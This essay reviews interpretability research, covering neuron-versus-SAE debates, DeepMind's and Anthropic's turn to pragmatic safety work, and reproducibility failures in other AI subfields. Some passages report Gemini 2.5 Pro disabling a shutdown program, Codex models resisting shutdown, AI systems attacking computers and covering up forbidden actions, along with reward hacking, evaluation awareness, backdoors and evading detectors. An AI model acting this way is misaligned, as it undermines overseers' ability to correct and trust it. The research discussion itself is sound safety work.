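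The second result is more impressive than the first. Random text is an easy comparison, because a description that is much too broad would still pass. If a neuron responds to Colorado, "American places" would distinguish most of the passages that activate it from random ones. Writing text that activates the neuron more strongly than any previous text requires identifying what the neuron responds to most.

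Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, and the Colorado neuron they use as an example also responds, rarely, to tornadoes. Most of their evidence concerns strong activations, where neurons have most of their influence. This is a limitation for finding dangerous flaws, because a model's occasional deception might depend on a neuron's rare responses, and a small average rise in loss could hide it.

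### Do neurons beat trained tools?

Independent work had already suggested that neurons were better features than the field had assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported the first empirical demonstration that the neurons in a model's MLP layers are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate an MLP layer's calculation. Many of their features were copies of single neurons. The others varied between training runs, but they represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron captured.

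In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, researchers at Anthropic, revisited the case against neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when it is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel author John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by those two topics, and an automated description of what activates it did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but most of these represent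 concepts related to the fact.

This considerably weakens the 2023 ratings as evidence. Both the ratings and the early image work focused mainly on what activates a neuron, so they could miss the same things, and neither was a fully independent confirmation of the other.

The follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons on safety tasks. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons in open models without labelled examples.

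| Task | How neurons did |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than keyword or similarity search, usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
| Steering | About as well as trained methods |
| Auditing | Helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models |

The detection result matters most where there are no labels, though a language model that reads the text doesn't need labels either. The steering result is less impressive than it sounds, because prompting had already outperformed the trained methods in *AxBench*.

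To audit fine-tuned models, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning. This helped reveal planted behaviours such as backdoors, which a secret trigger sets off. The comparison requires access to both versions of the model, which an outside auditor may not have. They also used it on models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a developer would want to know before releasing a model.

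### Who disagrees

Several prominent researchers think people have made too much of Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises their reactions, as reported by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic view of the field.

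Hilton's figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%. You can know what every employee of a company does and still not know why it went bankrupt. Cammarata himself says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some readers have taken his claims too far.

The most detailed objection concerns sparsity. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model, and that its test left out a "shared expert" that processes every token. When that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together, which is a more efficient way to choose them, lowers the share to 12%.

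inneratom-ai also tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The rise was much smaller in some other families, at only 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite.

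So even if every neuron in a large model is clean, there may be hundreds of thousands to read for each word. That is a serious obstacle to understanding a network fully, but a less serious one for tracing a single behaviour, which may involve far fewer neurons. The study's results do not fully support its title, because it has not yet tested whether neurons have one main job. inneratom-ai plans to test that next.

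The choice of text also matters. inneratom-ai found that neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens, although this may not apply to the model Goodfire used. testingthewaters wants to see the results on jailbreaks, system prompts and "glitch tokens", which are strings that make models behave strangely.

### Do the toy models still stand?

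The toy models showed that networks can overlap concepts under certain conditions, and Cammarata's essay doesn't refute that. The dispute is over whether and where real networks meet those conditions.

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is greater, but not in the MLP neurons, which do much of the computing. Overlapping concepts interfere slightly, so superposition everywhere would create too much noise. She also doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile for a network.

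If Linsefors is right, clean neurons and superposition can exist in the same model. SAEs would then still have a purpose in the residual stream, where researchers have trained many of them. But the polysemantic neurons that made them seem necessary would have been poor evidence that SAEs were needed.

### Goodfire's stake in the answer

A company that sells interpretability benefits if customers believe that models are readable. Goodfire could gain a lot. The Information reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition*, that OpenAI had considered buying it. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, also in The Information, reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks. Goodfire is also one of four outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*,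 so it may judge models with methods it has a commercial reason to defend as reliable.

Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so the two posts by Shone and Dunlap aren't completely disinterested either. But Anthropic also did much of the work that made dictionaries popular, and the posts cast doubt on its reasons. The best protection against bias is that Goodfire studied open models, which let inneratom-ai challenge its figures within three weeks. Outsiders can't check in the same way whether the results hold for the leading companies' private models.

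### Was the goal out of reach, or only the route wrong?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may have had disappointing results on downstream tasks because no method can make networks clear enough to reveal their dangerous flaws. Or it may be that researchers could have got closer, but lost time by choosing SAEs on thin evidence. A funder who believes the first explanation should look for other ways to make AI safe, while one who believes the second should fund another attempt to make networks clear.

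Researchers were more confident in choosing dictionaries than the evidence justified. They had compared dictionary features with neurons, but they preferred the dictionaries largely because of automated ratings, and later controls exposed weaknesses in those ratings. The choice may still have been right, since SAEs and transcoders have found concepts that single neurons don't represent.

If using SAEs was the main problem, neurons should do clearly better on the same tasks. So far, neurons seem to require less compute, because there is no dictionary to train, but they don't seem much more capable. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually still outperform neurons at detection.

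A fairer test would use the 56 models with hidden behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues built for *AuditBench*. One group of auditors would get neurons, another would get SAEs, and a third could only talk to the models. If the group with neurons found many more of the behaviours than either of the other groups, that would support another attempt at the original goal. If talking to the models worked just as well, cleaner neurons would not have brought the goal any closer, at least for flaws of this kind.

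## Why did leading teams change course, and is judging by tasks the right lesson?

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed course before anyone had run such a comparison. In three steps between March 2025 and December 2026, they moved from trying to understand networks fully to using partial understanding to solve particular safety problems. They said that progress had disappointed them, that newer AI models had opened up better research questions, and that they needed to help with safety work soon. Only the first reason is an open admission that they had missed a goal, though the other two can imply it.

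### March 2025: dropping a method

Google DeepMind lowered the priority of SAE research after its prediction about detecting harmful requests failed and other tests also went badly. It concluded that SAEs weren't useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them, not that they were useless.

The team was harsher about how it had spent 2024, writing that it had made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster by testing SAEs on tasks instead of tracking reconstruction and sparsity. Its new designs reduced the reconstruction error, but a perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and nobody knew what a smaller error would allow people to do. Nanda, who led the team, said in a talk that he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of that year. This is an unusually clear insider's description of drift, although it covers only one method and a short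 period.

### December 2025: dropping complete reverse-engineering

On 1 December 2025 the team announced a bigger change. It had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely and had adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Google DeepMind lists eight authors for the announcement, including Rajamanoharan and Conmy, who had helped design the Gated SAE, and Engels, who had helped test SAEs on 113 data sets. So some of the people who had built the tools backed the change themselves, rather than being overruled by critics.

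Disappointing progress was again one of the reasons, and this time Google DeepMind meant the whole field's progress as well as its own. It named several obstacles:

- SAEs still have a large reconstruction error. Bigger SAEs find concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error isn't just noise.
- Networks repair themselves. When researchers switch off one component, others take over some of its work, which makes the component look less important than it was.
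- Networks may store overlapping concepts across several layers, which makes them harder to separate.
- AI systems now write long chains of reasoning, with some randomness in each word, and use other software along the way. Explaining one action can mean explaining thousands of steps.
- Researchers can train networks to be easier to read, but the techniques show no sign of becoming cheap enough for leading models.

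The growth of AI agents changed the goal. A team could have become steadily better at explaining how a network chooses its next word and still ended up further from explaining what an AI system does over several hours.

Google DeepMind suspects that networks have some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. It thinks the field's successes came from the legible structure and that researchers have made little progress on the rest. If so, early successes were a poor guide to how far the field could get, because researchers had found the easy part first.

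The team also pointed to new opportunities. Recent models show evaluation awareness (recognising that they are being tested), reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and hints of scheming against their developers. People had theorised about evaluation awareness for years but saw only minor examples before 2025. Researchers have also become better at planting such behaviours in models, so they can study them with a known right answer. These changes explain some of the timing, but they don't excuse the months lost in 2024, because finding out whether SAEs help detect harmful requests didn't require a model with evaluation awareness.

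In the announcement, the team asks itself "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" and answers "Maybe?" It says it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, though it can't rule out that others with more time will succeed. But it feels "great" about its real goal of helping advanced AI turn out well, which it thinks does not require near-complete reverse-engineering. So the team admits missing an intermediate goal but denies that the final one has suffered. That may be right, but a team can hardly fail at a final goal this vague, and any team could retreat to it. The admission is valuable because the team said which goal it was dropping and why, so outsiders can disagree.

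The team says that it has a lot of autonomy and that people outside the AI companies, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for a similar approach. This suggests that the change wasn't simply a result of Google wanting more useful research. The team also thanks Rohin Shah for years of discussions and for being right about much of this "well before we were". Years of good arguments had therefore not been enough to change the team's direction. The team says it would have struggled to reach its conclusion about SAEs with any confidence if it hadn't tried them on tasks.

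### December 2026: a more urgent job

Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year, it had shifted substantially towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It was also starting to study how models think at other levels of abstraction. In May, Anthropic had already described the team as moving from mapping the mechanisms of models towards applying its methods to real models.

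The first reason Lindsey gives is urgent need. People can often catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its output and written reasoning, but Lindsey's team worries that this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Methods that inspect activations directly might catch misbehaviour that the text doesn't reveal.

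There have also been real incidents to investigate, in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To find the cause, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" or which part of the situation influenced it. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour.

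A team can leave a project that is going well because something more pressing has come up, so none of this amounts to admitting failure. But if Anthropic's researchers had expected to understand Claude fully within 18 months, these needs would have been a reason to finish that work, since full understanding would be the best possible tool for investigating an incident. Their choice suggests that they didn't expect it to arrive in time. MIRI's leaders had reached a similar conclusion about their own research in 2020.

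The shift is compatible with Anthropic's 2027 goal of detecting most model problems, which never strictly required full understanding. It fits less well with Amodei's hope for an "MRI" that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

### How Google DeepMind now chooses its work

Google DeepMind's procedure starts from a stepping-stone goal and a task that measures progress toward it. Suppose the aim is to catch an AI model that is secretly scheming. One stepping stone is identifying hidden goals in powerful future systems. The matching task today is an auditing game like the one Marks and colleagues ran.

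Another stepping stone is detecting deception, and a possible task is to catch models lying in ordinary use, for example about whether they faked the results of a software test. Google DeepMind is wary of this task because someone must first show that the examples are deception. Before starting, the team would ask whether success would change its view of how close it is to detecting deception. If a detector caught 95% of the false claims about software tests, but most of those claims came from confusion, the team would learn little about models that deceive on purpose and should choose a different task.

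It then starts with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's reasoning. One investigation concerned models that resisted being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown program, even after being asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like a drive for self-preservation.

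The researchers read Gemini's reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which of two instructions to follow, as it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. They tested this by telling it that shutdown took priority over everything else, and it then complied every time. They never had to look inside the network. (The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so this explanation may not cover every model.)

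When research starts from curiosity, Google DeepMind sets a time limit instead of choosing a task first. It aims for two weeks, and the researchers pause every few days to ask whether they have found anything interesting. At the end, they look for a task that would confirm their idea. If they can't find one, they should drop the project or set one more time limit, preferably after talking to someone who isn't involved. The confirmation must also make sense outside interpretability. Finding an SAE feature that seems to represent evaluation awareness is weak evidence, while showing that steering with a vector makes a model blackmail people more often is better evidence.

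Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin took roughly this approach when they compared a reasoning model, which has had extra training in working through problems, with the base model it was made from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. When the researchers made the base model continue from "Wait", it reconsidered fairly well. This suggested that the extra training had mostly taught the model when to reconsider, since the base model could already do so.

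To test this idea, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They thought of the test only after they had the idea, an order that Google DeepMind considers perfectly acceptable.

The procedure is stricter about which models researchers explore. Google DeepMind doesn't recommend starting with toy networks or tiny language models, because findings from them may not apply to larger models. It would accept such a project only if it had a convincing goal and task. Much of the field's early work, including the study of two-layer transformers by Elhage and colleagues, would have had trouble meeting that standard.

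The procedure is a better way of noticing failure than what came before, but it is incomplete. It specifies which task to judge progress by and when to judge it (at the end of the two weeks), but the threshold is whatever would change the researchers' minds, and they judge that themselves. People who have put months into a method can find reasons to be impressed by a modest result. Writing down beforehand which score would count as success, and giving the final decision to the person outside the project, would fix most of this with very little effort.

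### Can full understanding be its own test?

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, defended the older aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The researcher compared full understanding to a debugger, which shows programmers what their software is doing at each step. Without one, programmers add lines that print a few values, run the program again and guess. A debugger can show them at once that they had made a false assumption. Such understanding of a model might likewise settle whether it is scheming when its behaviour fits several explanations.

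The defence also relies on future AI being very different from today's. Knowing why a safety method works gives you a better chance of predicting when it will stop working, which may otherwise happen without warning.

The OpenAI researcher agrees that a field needs good feedback but thinks ambitious interpretability already has it. In one test, researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use only that explanation to predict the feature's activity, and put the predictions into the network in place of the real values. If the explanation is right, the network should work as well as before. A vague explanation that might pass an automated rating would fail this test. For example, if a feature responds only to French recipes but is explained as "French text", the predicted activity will be wrong for every French news article.

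Causal scrubbing is another test, used to check explanations of circuits. Researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. If the model's behaviour changes, the explanation is incomplete.

The researcher acknowledges that the strongest tests of this kind give every existing method "a score of precisely zero". The field therefore has to start with weaker tests and replace them with stronger ones as it improves. Researchers have little incentive to make the switch, because a result on a stricter test looks less impressive than an older result on an easier one. The proposed remedy is for researchers to value rigour more, but scientists rarely change what they reward just because someone asks them to.

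A test that every method fails can't help researchers choose between two new ones, but it does show how far away the goal is. The GPT-4 SAE's high loss recovered could easily make a funder think the job was nearly done. A zero on a stricter test would have given a more accurate impression, and reporting both results would take little extra work.

Researchers have made measurable progress on weaker tests. In 2022 the "IOI paper" traced how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit it found used more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and left out the MLP layers. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, OpenAI's newer method explains behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

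The newer test is also slightly stricter. To check that nothing outside a circuit matters, researchers replace each activation outside it with its average. The 2022 study averaged over sentences from the same task, so the averages could still carry information those sentences share, such as that each contains two names. OpenAI's researchers averaged over all kinds of training text, which removes most of that information.

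But they trained new models to have simple circuits, whereas the 2022 study explained a circuit in an existing model. The OpenAI researcher guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models, and hopes to produce a readable version of GPT-1, a 2018 language model, and then apply the lessons to GPT-2. That could be a good checkable goal if someone added a threshold and a date.

A commenter on the post doubted that "full understanding" could have a clear meaning. If it means that one person understands everything about a model, it is impossible, because the model contains too much detail. If it means that a person can answer any particular question given enough time, they could be certain of an answer only by ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes it, which again requires knowing everything. The remaining option is to give more reliable answers than simpler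 methods do, and the commenter asked why anyone would call that ambitious rather than pragmatic.

The argument is a reason to be less certain, but researchers still differ substantively in how much of a network they try to explain. The commenter also wanted ambitious research to continue, because it might produce new tools and remain useful if the way AI works changes.

Another commenter gave a better reason to continue the research. If developers use a detector's warnings to correct a model, they may train the model to evade the detector. A deeper understanding might let them find and fix the cause of a problem, and might be harder for a model to evade. The commenter would call a research programme promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. By that standard, a programme that scores zero today can still be promising, but a funder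 would have to wait a long time to learn whether it had failed.

### Would asking for a path to impact rule out discoveries?

In the discussion below Google DeepMind's announcement, a commenter named Richard objected to asking researchers how their work will have an impact. He argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that the uses of the biggest ones are almost impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their work around its later uses, especially if they had considered only plans that would be useful within ten years.

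Google DeepMind thinks this might be true. Its team members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research there should be, and they want some of the field to continue with it. But they expect researchers to do too much of it anyway, because researchers enjoy it. They add that the hard part is finding out which ideas are great, since anyone can persist with an idea. The examples of Newton and Darwin don't settle the matter, because few people remember those who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing.

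The disagreement depends on how often valuable research directions look promising early. As an invented example, suppose one direction in twenty is valuable and a researcher has fifty weeks. Spending 25 weeks on each of two directions gives about a 10% chance of finding a valuable one, assuming that 25 weeks is always long enough to recognise it. Spending two weeks on each of 25 directions gives about a 47% chance of spotting at least one, if half of all valuable directions look promising within two weeks. If fewer than about 8% of them do, the longer attempts are better. The example ignores the time needed to follow up a promising start, but it suggests that both sides should look at how soon past discoveries showed signs of working.

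The two-week limit is also a default, and Google DeepMind accepts that some research, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer. It says researchers can treat the limit as a date for checking in, and carry on if they have more ideas. It also lets people work on a hard problem for years while changing their approach every two weeks. It wants to prevent people from continuing without ever having decided to.

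Richard later refined his objection by distinguishing between scientific work on making AI safe, engineering work, and work whose main result is evidence to persuade politicians or company leaders. Ambitious interpretability had aimed to be science, while pragmatic interpretability aims to be engineering, and he feared that the pragmatic kind would often end up as persuasion. A project to stop models from behaving differently when tested could help fix models, but it could also become a way to produce alarming examples.

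This would be a case of quiet replacement. A funder could check for it by counting the projects that led a developer to change a model. The count would matter most for projects that promised a fix, since persuasive evidence can be worth having on its own.

Others in the discussion thought that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that many of these together could greatly reduce the risk from AI. Richard doubted that such work reliably helps, and thought that some of it could do harm. Another commenter replied that curiosity can do harm too, because it had driven much of the progress in AI that now worries people. This part of the dispute depends on how hard people think it is to make AI safe, and Richard and his critics would probably disagree about that even if they agreed about every experiment.

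### When the task replaces the understanding

Researchers can also come to care more about a task's score than about what it was supposed to show. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment illustrates this danger, although Google DeepMind uses it to argue for tasks. A team that tried to maximise the measured rate of misaligned behaviour would have looked for whichever vector made the model behave worst, and might have found one that simply made it malicious. Google DeepMind warns that optimising for this number would be "actively bad".

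Anthropic's researchers could safely try to maximise a score for how well steering suppressed evaluation awareness, but this was not enough either. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. The researchers couldn't tell from the score which vectors, if any, had changed what the model believed about its situation, so they had to explore further.

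Lindsey, whose team did this work, uses tasks differently than Google DeepMind does. By Google DeepMind's account, he finds them valuable for checking a final result but not very helpful along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. The steering experiment began when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use.

Another project, led by Christina Lu, began with the question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a definite goal before noticing that the direction in which the activations varied most seemed to represent the assistant character. That gave them a task, which was to test whether strengthening this direction made the model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have made no progress if the team had started by looking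 for tasks.

It attributes Lindsey's success to his team's early access to new models and good judgement about what to pursue, and says most researchers are unlikely to have either. The point about access is convincing, because when almost nobody has studied a model, even a researcher exploring without a plan is likely to find something. Good judgement is a weaker reason to skip the safeguards, since most researchers believe they have it and only later results show who was right. Lindsey's approach still ends with a task, so the two teams mainly disagree about when to introduce it.

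Google DeepMind also points out that a task can test understanding directly. Researchers who think they know why a model deceives people can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception. Similarly, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, as researchers have claimed, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful ones. Critics can test such predictions without anyone having to show that they are useful.

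Even a task about understanding can have a shortcut. In the hidden-goal auditing game, for instance, semantic search could succeed because the training data included some obviously suspicious documents. Google DeepMind therefore advises researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own tasks, by asking how a method could succeed without making progress toward the stepping-stone goal and by testing the method on different data. If success at the task stops reflecting progress toward the goal, they should change the task.

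### Tasks that suit only today's models

Judging by tasks also favours methods that work on current models. Google DeepMind expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, at least if they arrive soon. If those systems turn out to be different, it thinks most other experimental safety research will also be in trouble, including much of the more fundamental interpretability work. It considers studying the newest models a fairly safe strategy, because researchers can adapt as the models change.

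Events since then partly support the objection. In December 2025 Google DeepMind called reading a model's written reasoning "remarkably convenient and powerful", and this method explained Gemini's resistance to being shut down. A year later, Lindsey changed his team's priorities, and one of his main reasons was concern that the method was becoming less reliable. The simplest method in 2025 may be among the first to stop working, and a comparison on 2025 models would not have shown this.

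Google DeepMind's rule allows for this, because it tells researchers to move to more complicated methods when simple ones fail. But those methods will be available only if someone kept working on them while simpler ones did better. If every team had dropped the methods that did worse than reading a model's written reasoning, few tools would be ready for models that leave their reasoning out. Google DeepMind doesn't ask every team to do that. It describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and argues only that the next researcher choosing a project should usually choose a pragmatic one.

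Tasks can still help judge methods meant for the future if researchers change the rules. Google DeepMind suggests simulating a model too clever for people to follow by barring researchers from reading the output of today's model and letting them show it only to a weaker model. Researchers could hide the model's written reasoning in the same way. A method that reads activations would then have to beat the best alternative that works without that text. If it still lost, its supporters could no longer say that the test was designed for the wrong kind of model.

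## Have other AI subfields found the same thing?

Researchers in at least five other areas of AI have found that years of reported improvement had brought them little closer to their goal. In some areas they had used the wrong measure, and in others the measure was reasonable but they had compared new methods with badly tuned old ones. The best-known of these findings date from 1966 to 2020, and the subfields have changed since then.

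### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. A doctor might use one to check whether a network had diagnosed pneumonia from the patient's lungs or from a label in the corner of the X-ray. Developers hoped the maps would help them debug models, find bias and satisfy regulators.

The simplest saliency maps use the gradient, which shows, for each pixel, how much the network's score for a label such as "bird" would change if that pixel changed slightly. Researchers designed many alternatives and often judged them by eye, so a map seemed good if it neatly outlined the bird.

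In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output. A map that explains the network should change a great deal as the weights are replaced. They also trained smaller networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. For example, if a map stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

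Gradient maps and GradCAM's coarser heatmaps changed, as they should, when the network's layers were randomised. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values, gave the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised, and so did Guided GradCAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a network.

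Two other methods, integrated gradients and "gradient times input", failed when judged by eye but not when measured numerically. The bird's outline stayed visible after several steps, although the maps soon no longer showed which pixels counted for "bird" and which counted against it. Both methods roughly multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have a value of zero, so the map is blank there whatever the network has learned, and the digit's shape remains visible.

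*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation check depend on the images used. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* had used ordinary images. The later paper used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the right label, and Guided Backprop passed on these. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still not help with a downstream task.

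Researchers also tried removing the pixels that a map ranked highest. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), one team did this, retrained the networks, and found that several methods were little better than a random ranking. Later work showed that the results of such tests can depend on what replaces the removed pixels.

People who design saliency methods now have a routine check that they lacked before 2018. For example, *SVD-Fusion CAM* (November 2026) reported a randomisation check alongside its other scores, because a method can score well on the others while largely ignoring the model. People who use the maps have changed their practice less. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) criticises papers on spotting AI-made images because they typically show a few maps as illustrations, so readers can't tell whether the maps are informative or would highlight the same region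 in any picture. It adds that the maps have some value, since several methods beat a random baseline on ordinary object recognition.

### Recommender systems

A recommender system predicts which films, songs or products a person will want. Researchers usually test one by hiding some of each user's past choices and checking how many appear in a short list of recommendations. In the late 2010s, many papers reported that neural networks predicted users' choices better than older methods.

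Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four leading conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed neural methods for making lists of recommendations. They asked the researchers for any missing code or data and waited 30 days, but could reproduce only 7 of the 18. They then compared those 7 with simple methods, trying 35 settings for most of the simple ones. One of these recommends the most popular items to everyone, and another recommends items that attracted the same users as the items a person has already chosen.

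Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural methods. On data from the review site Epinions, a list of the five most popular items contained the hidden choice 54% of the time, compared with 42% for one neural method's list. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods, but its lead over a well-tuned linear model from 2011 was at most 5% and disappeared on one of the measures.

Another neural method seemed to beat the best simple one by 50% on a set of film ratings. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that the published test data favoured popular films far more than a random sample would. When they split the ratings at random, as the original paper described, the method found 18.4% of the hidden choices, while recommending the most popular films to everyone found 18.5%.

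They called this "phantom progress" and blamed it mainly on weak baselines. Researchers often said little about how they had tuned the older methods, or compared a new neural network only with other neural networks. Once a weak method became the standard to beat, a paper could report an improvement without beating the best older methods. Results had therefore stalled, at least among the methods the study could reproduce, while published comparisons showed progress. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the study to 12 reproducible methods and showed that simple methods could beat 11 of them.

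The field's main conference, RecSys, responded in 2020 by opening a track for reproducibility papers, which grew from 2 papers that year to 22 in 2025. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) reviewed all 51 of the track's papers and found that the track had made research more transparent but had mostly kept the same few datasets and scores in use. Many studies still split their data at random, although experts have long recommended training on users' earlier choices and testing on later ones.

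From 2023 the track also accepted other kinds of paper, such as new datasets, and attempts to repeat earlier work became a minority. The reform had itself drifted from its purpose, but the organisers noticed within about three years and narrowed the track's scope again in 2026.

Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, repeated the 2019 study with neural methods meant to infer what a user is shopping or browsing for. They could run the code for 5 of 13 papers, or 38%, almost the same share as in 2019. Each of the five performed consistently worse than at least one traditional method. In one dataset, training and test data overlapped for 17,290 of 23,566 users, so a system could score well by memorizing its training data.

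This is strong evidence that the old problems continued after the first warning, but weaker evidence about how people work today. At least two of the five methods date from 2020 and 2021, so their designers had little time to respond to it. Two of the three people who ran the new study also ran the original, which suggests that the field still relied partly on the same few people to check its claims.

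### Metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together and different ones far apart. An image search can then find more photographs of the same kind of bird, and a phone can check whether two photographs show the same face. The usual score is how often an image's nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. Researchers often tried to raise this score by inventing new loss functions, the formulas that training minimizes.

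A classic example from 2006, the triplet loss, compares an image with one of the same class and one of a different class. For a photograph of a robin, these might be a second robin and a sparrow:

loss = max(0, distance to second robin − distance to sparrow + margin)

If the distances are 0.4 and 0.6, a margin of 0.1 gives a loss of 0, so training doesn't move the three images. A margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.8, so training keeps moving them even though the second robin is already closer than the sparrow.

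Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that a 2016 paper had set the margin to 1, although the best value tended to be around 0.1, and had used only a small part of the information in each batch of images. Many later papers cited low scores for the old losses instead of running those losses properly. Some of these scores seem to have come from the 2016 paper. Many of the later papers then reported relative improvements of over 100% on the contrastive loss, another old loss, from 2006.

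The comparisons were unfair in other ways too. One widely cited paper used a better starting network than its competitors. On a dataset of car photographs, that network scored 43.5% before any metric learning, while the competitors' network scored 33.9%. Most papers also used settings tuned on the test set, which inflated their final scores.

Musgrave and colleagues trained the same network, with the same image processing, on 13 losses and a variant of one of them. They tuned each loss on separate data and averaged the results of ten training runs. The table gives the share of images whose nearest neighbour was in the right class.

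| Images | No metric learning | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best method from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 46.9% | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 50.7% | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The newer methods gained three or four percentage points on two datasets and nothing on the third. Even these gains are slightly overstated, because the last column shows the best of 12 methods, chosen after seeing the results. On the products dataset, it was easy to get a high value on another popular score, which measures how well the images form clusters. Networks with random weights got between 73 and 81 out of 100.

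Some researchers adopted fairer tests, but not always as their main ones. *Generalized Sum Pooling for Metric Learning* (2023) made a fair procedure its main test and moved the conventional one to the supplement. *Potential Field Based Deep Metric Learning* (2024) began with the conventional comparison and added the stricter protocol. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) put its "reality check" in an appendix and left a full comparison of recent methods to others. In *Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning* (2024), Patel, Tolias and Matas reported that tuning on the test set still appeared common.

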